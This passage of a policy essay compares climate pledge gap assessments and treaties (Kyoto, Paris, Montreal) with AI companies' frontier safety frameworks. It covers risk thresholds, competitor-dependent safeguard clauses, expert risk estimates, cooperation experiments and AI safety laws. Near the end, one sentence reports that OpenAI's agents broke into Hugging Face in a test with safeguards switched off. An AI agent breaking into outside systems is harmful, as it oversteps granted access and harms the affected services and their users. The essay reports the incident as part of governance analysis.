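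The gap between the pledges and the limit can also widen for reasons unrelated to new policies. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributes the worse outlook partly to upward revisions of past emissions. A single gap figure therefore means little unless the assessor explains what changed since the last one.

### Why nobody can do the same sum for AI

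AI companies' pledges cover different dangers. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve safety frameworks, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, but only six clearly cover AI that automates AI research. Adding up the pledges on automated research would therefore leave out half of the companies. Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Cohere's concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

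The frameworks also differ in what they require. All twelve include safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine contain capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. A company that tests less thoroughly may place its model below a threshold that the same model would cross in a rival's tests.

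Even where companies cover the same danger, their triggers are hard to compare because they use different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with a world without generative AI, and Amazon looks for help beyond what public research and existing tools such as internet search provide.

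Suppose a group of novices has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, a 4% chance with the AI models already on sale, and a 5% chance with a new model. The new model adds 4 percentage points compared with 2021, but only 1 compared with the models already on sale. If one company used the first baseline and another used the second, adding their figures would mix two measures of risk.

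Some dangers may be missing from every pledge. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A country's climate pledge may be too small, but it covers a known gas. Assessors of AI pledges would also have to estimate the harm from scenarios that no company has examined.

### The rating of twelve frameworks

The conversion would be easier if each company stated how much risk it accepts. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI checked for this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rates the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and their reasoning, and suggested an improvement for each.

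Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling": a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
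| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The best examples of each practice, taken together, score lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, the part a gap assessment depends on most. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. The best examples score much higher on governance, probably because companies can borrow those practices from other industries.

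The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that their scores involve subjective judgement, are based on what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does, and reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. The criteria come mainly from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, whose first author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the rating. A low score therefore partly measures how far a company is from one group's idea of good practice, though that group drew on aviation and nuclear power.

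The ratings can't replace the missing risk estimates, because a company that scores 34% isn't necessarily half as dangerous as one that scores 17%. It may have a much more capable model or many more users. But the ratings do show that outsiders would currently have to supply most of the numbers themselves.

### What experts expect to remain after practical precautions

Another way to look for a gap is to estimate how much risk will remain in total, without adding up the pledges. In the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts from 37 countries did this for 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in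 losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

The experts did this once for a world with no additional precautions against AI risk and once for a world where governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The second set of answers is the closest available estimate of the risk left after feasible mitigation.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
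|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

Without new precautions, the experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With practical precautions, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

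None of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison lists environmental harm, unemployment or concentration of power among its main threats. These are three of the five largest remaining risks, and the pledges would leave them mostly unaddressed even if every company kept every one. Governments may be better placed to deal with them, for example through taxes or competition law.

It is tempting to combine the 24 figures into one total. If each risk had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be:

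1 − 0.95^24 = 71%

The Delphi researchers warn against this kind of reading. They didn't ask for the combined probability, and catastrophes of different kinds are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap, since a biological attack planned with AI could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would equal the largest single figure, 12%. Spread evenly over five years, that chance is about 2.5% a year, or 25 times a limit of 1 in 1,000.

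The estimates may well be too high. Experts who choose to answer surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. The researchers say their results are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. Even if the 12% were ten times too high, the yearly risk would still be more than twice the limit of 1 in 1,000.

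The 100 billion dollar threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than it sounds. If the experts counted accumulated losses, the cyber damage that Anterola and colleagues estimate for unfiltered public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would reach it within two years.

The study's main weakness for a gap assessment is that the experts had no common idea of what "pragmatic" precautions include. The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The study is decent evidence that moderate effort would leave more risk than other industries tolerate. It can't show whether the pledges companies have made amount to moderate effort, or which company should do more.

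### Pledges that weaken when a rival's do

A gap assessor would also have to deal with pledges that change when other companies change theirs. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found six companies whose frameworks account, or might account, for competitors' models when measuring marginal risk.

| Company | What the framework allowed in October 2025 | What it compared the model with |
|---|---|---|
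| Anthropic | Weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection | The other developer's model |
| OpenAI | Weaker safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones | The rival's model |
| Google DeepMind | Weaker security for a model whose abilities are much like those of less secure public models | Publicly available models |
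| Meta | No "critical" rating unless an attack would be impossible without this particular model | Whatever else attackers could use |
| Microsoft | A lower risk rating if the model adds little to available tools | Existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | No threshold crossed unless the model adds materially to public research and tools | Existing tools, possibly including other models |

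OpenAI's clause had the most conditions. It let the company relax its safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it required the company to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim. Google DeepMind had dropped its broader condition about other companies the month before. Anthropic replaced its clause with competitor-dependent duties in February 2026, and OpenAI has since been rewriting its framework.

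If two companies release models that can each help attackers carry out the same attack, the attack no longer depends on either one. Read literally, Meta's definition would then put neither model above the critical threshold, although the danger is at least as great as when only one existed. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

OpenAI used two baselines for the same kind of danger. It compared a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, but it could compare the model with a rival's to decide how strong the safeguards should be. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still get weaker safeguards because a rival was already selling a dangerous model.

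### The case for and against comparing with competitors

There are good reasons to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds. It is usually easier to estimate than total risk, and a company shouldn't get the blame for help that criminals could already find in a library. If attackers can switch freely to a less protected model, a company's extra safeguards may cost money, delay its products and annoy honest users without preventing any attacks. A company that added them anyway could also lose customers to a less careful rival.

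The difficulty is that a company must get three judgements right before it can safely relax. It has to know that the rival's model really has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave the total risk about the same. If a company has an independent 80% chance of being right about each, it is right about all three only about half the time:

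0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 51%

Companies struggle to judge their own models, as Anthropic did when it assessed its models against its biological thresholds, and they know far less about a competitor's. Rivals may exaggerate their models' abilities or keep their safeguards secret, and a rival's safeguard may work differently from a company's own but be just as strong. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, could help, but companies also have a commercial reason to believe that a rival is careless.

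The third judgement depends on the type of harm. Suppose five companies' models each cause 2 billion dollars a year in harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. If one company becomes careless and its harm rises to 6 billion, the total goes from 10 billion to 14 billion. If the other four then relax until each causes 5.9 billion, they are all still more protective than the careless company, but the total is:

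6 + 4 × 5.9 = 29.6 billion dollars a year

OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this as long as the company applies it strictly to itself, but a promise only to do better than the worst competitor would not.

Williams and colleagues point out that other industries rarely reason this way. An aircraft maker could hardly persuade a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport rules do use a relative standard, but it pushes standards up by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. An AI company would instead be comparing itself with a less careful rival.

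The clauses could also cause legal trouble. If a company recognises a danger, protects people against it and later weakens that protection, it can't easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The European Union's code of practice seems to let companies measure security risks against open models, but it's less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks, such as misuse by a model's own users.

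On balance, the argument for these clauses holds for a narrow class of misuse, where attackers can easily switch models and the company has good evidence about the other model. That is a poor basis for a general right to relax safeguards. Even in those cases, the careless rival's model adds to the total risk, and a government still has to address it.

### How small increases compound

Comparing each release with the models already available also lets the baseline rise. Suppose each of ten successive releases adds "only" 10% to the risk that exists at the time. The total after the tenth is:

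1.10^10 = 2.59 times the original risk

Each release adds 10% to a total that already includes the earlier increases, so ten releases multiply the original risk by about 2.6 rather than doubling it. If the original risk is $5 billion a year, the eighth release takes it past a limit of $10 billion, and the tenth takes it to about $13 billion. Five companies that each release two models a year would reach that level in twelve months, even though every release would pass the 10% test.

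The calculation assumes that newer models add to the danger of older ones without replacing them, and that defences don't improve. If companies withdraw old models, or if hospitals and banks repair their software faster, risk will grow more slowly. But a test that measures only the latest increase in risk can't show whether these changes are offsetting earlier increases. The Frontier Model Forum has warned about the gradual build-up of risk, or "risk creep".

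A fixed baseline avoids the drift. If a regulator measured every release against the original 5 billion dollars and required a review once the total had risen by half, the fifth release would trigger the review. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 works somewhat like this. But almost every new model will eventually look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, and experts will find it harder each year to imagine what attackers would do without AI.

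Companies could report both the increase in risk since a fixed date, which would show how much the total has changed, and the increase over current models, which would show how much one release contributes. UNEP did something similar when it reported the climate gap against both the old path and the new one.

### What companies would have to publish

A gap report for AI would need much more from each company than a safety framework. At a minimum, the company would have to publish:

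1. the dangers its pledge covers, using a list that all companies share, and the ones it leaves out
2. the most harm or the highest probability of catastrophe it will accept each year, with a range
3. the risk model behind that figure, including the number of attackers, their chance of success and the harm per success
4. the date and tools it uses as a baseline, and a recalculation on the old baseline whenever it changes
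5. how many people use its models, who can get access, and how easily attackers could switch to or from a rival's model
6. its current estimate of the risk from all its models, including those it uses only internally, so that others can compare its practice with its pledge
7. which pledges it will keep whatever happens and which depend on competitors

The fifth item would let an assessor decide when to add the companies' figures and when to treat them as overlapping. The last would let the assessor total conditional and unconditional pledges separately, much as UNEP separates unconditional pledges from those that depend on outside support. Suppose each of the five companies pledges to keep its expected harm to 2 billion dollars if all the others do the same, and to 3 billion otherwise. The conditional pledges add up to 10 billion and meet the limit. If one company refuses, the condition fails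 for the other four, and the total goes back to 15 billion.

Current law requires only some of this. As METR records, the European code asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, but they can define these levels by capability alone. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds. Neither rule requires a common unit or baseline, so a company can comply without giving an assessor figures that can be added to those of other companies.

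Companies would reasonably refuse to publish some details, such as how users get around their filters. They could give these to an independent body that checks the calculation and publishes only the result, as Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report. For biological weapons, where experts can't yet agree on a useful number, the body might have to report which safeguards each company has, without giving a total.

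Even for cyberattacks, the first totals would be very uncertain. If each pledge of 3 billion dollars could allow anywhere from 1.5 billion to 6 billion in harm, the five pledges together would allow between 7.5 billion and 30 billion. The total might exceed the limit by as much as 20 billion dollars, or not at all. A government could still see which assumptions account for most of the range, such as how often criminals get past customer checks, and ask companies to test those before the next round of pledges.

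## Which duties governments and companies accept and keep

People who compare the two methods often say that top-down duties would be adequate but that governments and companies will accept only pledges, which fall short. Environmental treaties are the best test of this claim because governments have tried both methods and seen the results.

A treaty's effect depends on who joins, how much it requires of them and whether they comply. Suppose AI developers cause 15 billion dollars of expected harm a year and the limit is 10 billion. A strict treaty requires members to halve the harm from their models, but its members cause only 40% of the total. If they all comply, it removes 3 billion dollars of harm. A mild treaty that covers every developer but requires only a 10% cut removes 1.5 billion, again with full compliance. The strict treaty would meet the limit if its members caused two-thirds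 of the harm, and the mild one would meet it if the required cut were a third.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, totalling about 5% below 1990 levels. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, thinks the negotiators misjudged American politics. The treaty exempted developing countries from cuts, and American politicians feared that China would keep growing on cheap coal while American companies paid to cut their emissions. Canada ratified the treaty, but its emissions rose far above its target, and it announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

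The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their commitments. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their targets allowed. Those nine went over by about 1% of all the emissions under the cap, and they made up the difference with permits and credits from abroad, as the treaty allowed. Perlo's claim that many countries fell short of their targets is true only of domestic emissions, and only for a quarter of these countries.

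This record makes compliance look somewhat better than it was. The 36 countries do not include the United States or Canada, two of the countries with the most to lose, because both had already dropped out. Emissions in the former Eastern Bloc had also fallen sharply when its industry collapsed after 1990, which made many targets there easy to meet, although the group as a whole would have complied without that drop. Fear of punishment probably explains little of the compliance. A country could postpone Kyoto's penalties indefinitely or escape them by withdrawing (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025, *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*).

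World emissions kept rising because the fastest-growing economies had no targets. Kyoto therefore does not fit the common claim well. The industrialised countries that stayed in the treaty accepted binding duties and kept them, but those duties would have been too weak to protect the climate even if the United States had joined.

### Paris

Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, and the parties revise their pledges every five years. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined a few months later and left again in January 2026. Almost every other country stayed both times, so the agreement has at least survived the loss of a very large emitter.

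Harvard International Review attributes the Paris Agreement's wide membership to each country's freedom to choose its own target. The same freedom lets governments make small or unrealistic promises if they expect no consequences. They may also hesitate to criticise one another for fear of drawing attention to their own records. Perlo calls Paris "a meager pact" after 21 years of annual conferences. Governments found its pledges acceptable, but UNEP's figures show that they still fall well short of the goal.

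### Montreal

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main counterexample to the claim. It set binding limits on CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer and were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments at first agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within a few years they agreed to phase them out almost completely, and they later added other gases. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

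One reason is that members restrict trade in these gases with countries outside the treaty. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) explains why this works. Suppose that joining costs a country 3 billion dollars. The treaty protects the ozone layer above that country whether it joins or not, so it would rather stay out. If staying out costs it 5 billion dollars in lost trade, it will join. But if only a few countries are members, it might lose just 1 billion dollars in trade, so it would still stay out. The threat of losing trade therefore works only if each country expects enough others to join.

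Countries accepted the Montreal Protocol partly because of its trade restrictions, but also because chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, so people did not have to give up their refrigerators. Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund. This was easier to defend in rich countries than Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, because every country would eventually face the same duty.

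Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating by sampling the air, so they didn't need permission from whoever was responsible.

| | Kyoto | Paris | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | No United States; no targets for developing countries; Canada left | Almost every country, but the United States left twice | Every UN member |
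| Depth | About 5% below 1990 for industrialised countries | Whatever each country chooses | At first a halving of CFCs, then an almost complete phase-out |
| Compliance | All 36 full participants, some with credits from abroad | No legal duty to achieve a pledge | High, with some cheating |
| Outcome | World emissions kept rising | Pledges fall short of the goal | The ozone layer is recovering |

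Comparing three treaties cannot show whether the Montreal Protocol succeeded because of its design or because CFCs were easier to replace than coal and oil. Laboratory experiments can help, because researchers can change the rules while keeping the problem the same.

### When a group knows where the danger begins

In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, 400 German students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest version, everyone lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. The cheapest way to reach 150 was to buy all 100 cheap chips and 50 expensive ones. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

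Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the danger point avoided the loss. Half of the 20 knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and they avoided it as often as the other half. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

For the other 20 groups, the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after the students had paid. These groups proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than the groups that knew the danger point, but they bought about half as many chips. Sixteen of them were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it and also suffered it. Among students who knew the danger point, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with roughly a fifth of those who didn't know it.

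### Why uncertainty weakens cooperation

Suppose a group of ten students needs 150 chips, and nine of them have bought 15 each. Buying the last 15 costs the tenth student €6 and saves that student €15, so the student would lose money by cheating. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as a case where "nature herself enforces an agreement".

Now suppose the danger point is somewhere between 100 and 200. Once the group has 100 chips, each extra one lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to its buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05:

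0.01 × €15 + €0.05 = €0.20

An expensive chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the ten students together. A selfish student won't buy one, because the student's own share of that benefit is less than €1. If all ten are selfish, nobody buys one, and they are all worse off than if everyone had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone gains by cooperating but each does better by leaving it to the others.

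A narrower range makes each chip matter more. An expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95, so it pays for itself only if the range is no wider than about 16 chips:

€15 ÷ €0.95 = 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups per range.

| Danger point (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
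|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicts. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two experiments probably share those groups and are not fully independent.

Real negotiators meet more than once and can learn more about the danger along the way. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups that had to raise a known 120 dollars had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance fell to 42% when the required sum could be anything up to 240 dollars. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed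 this range. A warning that narrowed it to between 84 and 156 dollars made no difference. Narrowing it to between 108 and 132 dollars raised the chance to 61%, but with so few groups this improvement could be luck.

Uncertainty doesn't always do this much damage. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger experiment, with 750 people, in which uncertainty significantly reduced contributions only when the target was demanding. Players who faced an uncertain danger point gave about as much as those who knew it when they had to give up about half of their money on average, but less when they had to give up three-quarters. Similarly, when the students in the 2012 experiment didn't know the danger point, more than a third of them bought exactly ten chips, the number they could get cheaply.

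### What the experiments imply for a limit on AI risk

Nobody knows which abilities would make an AI model catastrophic, or how close current models are to having them. If AI companies behave like the students, they will accept cheap precautions, such as testing and reporting, and publicly agree to ambitious goals. They will be much less willing to delay a profitable model, because each company can tell itself that its next release probably won't be catastrophic.

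Announcing a limit doesn't solve this. A government may decide that society will accept 10 billion dollars of expected harm a year, but everyone knows that 10.1 billion is hardly worse than 9.9 billion. Climate negotiators have had the same difficulty with 2°C because it is a political target rather than a known point of danger.

A government can, however, make the penalty certain. Suppose a developer would gain 500 million dollars by releasing a model that breaks its capability threshold, and the fine is 600 million. If the threshold is clear, the developer does better to wait. If it is so vague that the developer has only a 50% chance of losing in court, the expected fine falls to 300 million and releasing the model is profitable. A threshold that depends on a phrase such as "significantly help" can bring back the uncertainty the law was meant to remove. But a precise threshold may measure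 the wrong thing.

If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth buying with any range up to 158 chips, wider than any the researchers tried. Countries that believed AI might destroy them could therefore have good reason to cooperate even if they had only a vague idea of where the danger begins. Finke sees a parallel in the history of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, and Finke argues that such beliefs led governments to accept international inspections they would otherwise have resisted.

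Whether a government or company holds back depends on how much its leaders think they could lose. Perlo contrasts Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who considers AI a possible threat to humanity's existence, with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such claims "complete B.S." A company whose leaders agree with LeCun will not hold back out of fear. Even leaders who agree with Bengio may go ahead if they expect their rivals to do so.

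### Whether review makes pledges stronger

The Paris Agreement relies on countries reviewing one another's pledges and progress. To see what such review adds, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, gave 195 students a similar game in groups of five. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to lose €20 per member, and the risk then fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. In some groups, the students graded one another after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end, using the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient).

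Students who expected a review set higher targets and pledged more, but most of them didn't contribute significantly more. The best results came from groups that knew they would be graded at the end, which contributed 19% more than groups without a review and cut the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. This improvement would be valuable if it is real, but it falls just short of statistical significance. The students also graded themselves more generously than they graded one another, and an AI company might do the same when it assesses its own safety framework.

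Free riders caused much of the failure. Only one of the 11 most successful groups had a member who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six least successful groups averaged more than one such member each. When the others saw how little these members had given, they cut their own contributions.

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and they would keep it but add other measures. They also warn that their results may be too favourable, since every student could see exactly what the others had given. Countries state their climate pledges in different terms, so it is hard to tell whether they are making similar sacrifices, and AI companies' pledges are even harder to compare.

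Del Ponte and colleagues added penalties like those in the Kyoto Protocol. In their experiment, 371 people in groups of three chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds, and higher production raised everyone's risk of losing that round's earnings. A group would do best if each member produced 19.2 units. After three rounds in which all groups played under the same basic rules, members of some groups could make pledges, vote on them and decide individually whether to join.

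| Rules | Joined | Kept their pledges | Average pledge | Average production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | – | 23.5 |
| Pledges | 85% | 90% | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| Pledges with fines | 80% | 98% | 26.3 | 24.0 |

Most players joined the agreement and nearly all of those who joined complied, but production didn't fall. The average pledge allowed players to produce more than they did without an agreement. Fines improved compliance, but players could avoid them by making weaker pledges or staying out. Production still didn't fall when players could also rate one another and the winner had a tree planted in their name.

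This matters when judging AI companies by whether they follow their own safety frameworks, because a perfect record may mean that a company is careful or that it promised almost nothing. The study is small and its players were not governments, but governments have the same incentive to promise little. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) reaches a related conclusion using a theoretical model in which each party chooses its own contribution and the parties then accept or reject the whole set. The resulting pledges are inefficient because the parties give different weight to one another's interests.

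Stronger rules can work if they are hard to avoid. Del Ponte and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which cooperation rose when the rule covered everyone and the penalty was large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In one experiment, the agreement took effect only if all the players joined, and those who broke it forfeited a deposit. AI companies could pay deposits too, though someone would have to decide fairly when a company should forfeit its deposit.

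### Whether shallow agreements deepen

Supporters of pledges can reply that governments unwilling to accept strict duties today can join a shallow agreement, learn to trust one another and tighten it later. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, which first required a halving of CFCs and later a phase-out.

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a similar path for companies. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, through industry associations, before regulators turned many of them into law. In AI, individual companies' policies led to joint commitments like those made in Seoul, which could become industry standards and eventually binding rules. By then, regulators would know which rules are workable. Pledges may also gain legal force without a new law. Courts often judge negligence by looking at what similar companies do, so once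 most developers have adopted a precaution, those that haven't can risk being found negligent.

Wildeford is not sure that AI companies will follow this path. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and world politics. More recently, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Aviation also had decades to turn its habits into law and could learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people, whereas a single AI catastrophe might be so large that nobody could try again.

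The treaties suggest what an agreement needs to become stricter over time. Montreal's first targets were modest, but they were binding, countries that didn't join faced trade restrictions, and substitutes made each further cut cheaper. Paris has regular revisions but no penalties, and its pledges have grown more slowly than its goal requires. Its five-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI. If the abilities of the best models doubled every year, they would grow 32-fold between revisions.

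A small group could instead start with strict duties and try to attract others. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, point to the joint announcement by the United States and China before the Paris conference, which many people saw as a way to encourage less willing countries. They add that most experts do not think governments have to choose between top-down and bottom-up methods.

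A climate club has trouble growing because outsiders benefit from its emissions cuts without making their own. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore think the club needs something it can withhold from outsiders, such as a new technology or better terms of trade. An AI club would have more to withhold, including advanced chips and access to its members' best models.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

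The small number of AI developers is the best reason for optimism. *Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of sources of greenhouse gases with a handful of leading AI companies and perhaps one or two dozen important states. Fewer parties can negotiate more easily and watch one another more closely, but each can also do more damage by breaking a promise or refusing to join. In the 2012 experiment, one student who broke a promise could ruin the outcome for a group of ten, and a treaty could fail in much the same way without the United States or China. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a declaration that Perlo calls watery.

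Past behaviour is not always a good guide to who will cooperate. *Notes from the other existential risk* uses China's record on climate to argue that AI negotiators shouldn't write the country off. China spent years refusing binding climate targets and helped cause the collapse of the Copenhagen summit in 2009, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined. The argument seems right, although China's change probably owes much to the profits from clean energy, and restraint in AI offers no such reward yet.

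Trade restrictions might work better for AI than for climate. Perlo notes that advanced computing power is concentrated in a few countries, which has no parallel in climate policy. If members of an agreement refused to sell chips to outsiders, many countries would lose more by staying out than by joining. The threat would weaken as outsiders learned to make their own chips, and it could split the world into rival groups. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found in the laboratory that tying trade to cooperation on a global problem can help or hurt, depending partly on how much the players gain from trade.

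Substitutes like those used under the Montreal Protocol are much harder to find for AI. A refrigerator works just as well with a different gas, but a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals. Companies can offer the dangerous ability only to vetted customers or sell models built for narrower tasks, but both usually mean giving up some revenue. *Notes from the other existential risk* also points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. People who call for restraint in AI are asking the public to give up possible benefits, as well as asking companies to give up profits.

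Poorer countries may object to limits on AI for the same reason they objected to climate targets. Harvard International Review reports fears that such limits would stop these countries from catching up. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and money to comply. An AI treaty could offer them access to safe models and computing power, which might be better for its leading members than a permanent exemption that their rivals could exploit.

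Perlo wants governments to draft enforceable AI agreements now, so that a text is ready when the risks become clearer. Sceptics say that nobody should negotiate strict duties before scientists agree on the danger, but he replies that governments began annual climate conferences in 1995, years before the scientific consensus was as strong as it later became. His own history of climate diplomacy is a reason for caution, since that early start led, after two decades, to an agreement he considers far too weak. Still, drafting takes little effort, and governments would have no time to write a good text during an emergency.

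A disaster might not make them use it either. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that hurricanes, floods and heatwaves have not led to action that matches the scale of the climate problem, because a crisis changes policy only when there are also new ideas and a movement to press for them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some commentators played the incident down as a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off.

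The biggest difference from the Montreal Protocol is probably that AI has no agreed measure of harm. Inspectors can count tonnes of CFCs at a factory or a border, and scientists can check the total in the air. Reviewers of AI pledges can't yet see how much risk each company has removed, and even the students in the review experiment, who knew exactly what everyone had given, barely changed their behaviour. For now, a treaty with penalties would have to base them on something inspectors can count, such as chips or training compute, though these are only loosely related to the danger.

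## Combining a common minimum with voluntary pledges

Governments have no agreed measure of harm to write into law, so they have mostly mixed the two methods. They fix some duties for every large developer, as in the top-down method, and let each company decide the rest, as in the bottom-up method. The designs differ in which duties they fix, and this affects how they can fail.

### Laws that require a framework but leave the thresholds open

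The simplest mixture makes safety frameworks compulsory without saying how strict their thresholds must be. Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a company chooses its own threshold levels, but the thresholds must be clear and measurable for each systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) that it identifies. The company must also explain how the thresholds guide its decisions, justify why the approach is safe, and leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out these requirements beside several companies' 2025 frameworks.

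California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws concern disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, so someone examines a company's practices before anything goes wrong.

A federal bill drafted in June 2026 shows in more detail how audits could work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in revenue and a frontier model would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American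 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who think these provisions draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors later split the draft into eleven bills and that its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary version of the same design. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

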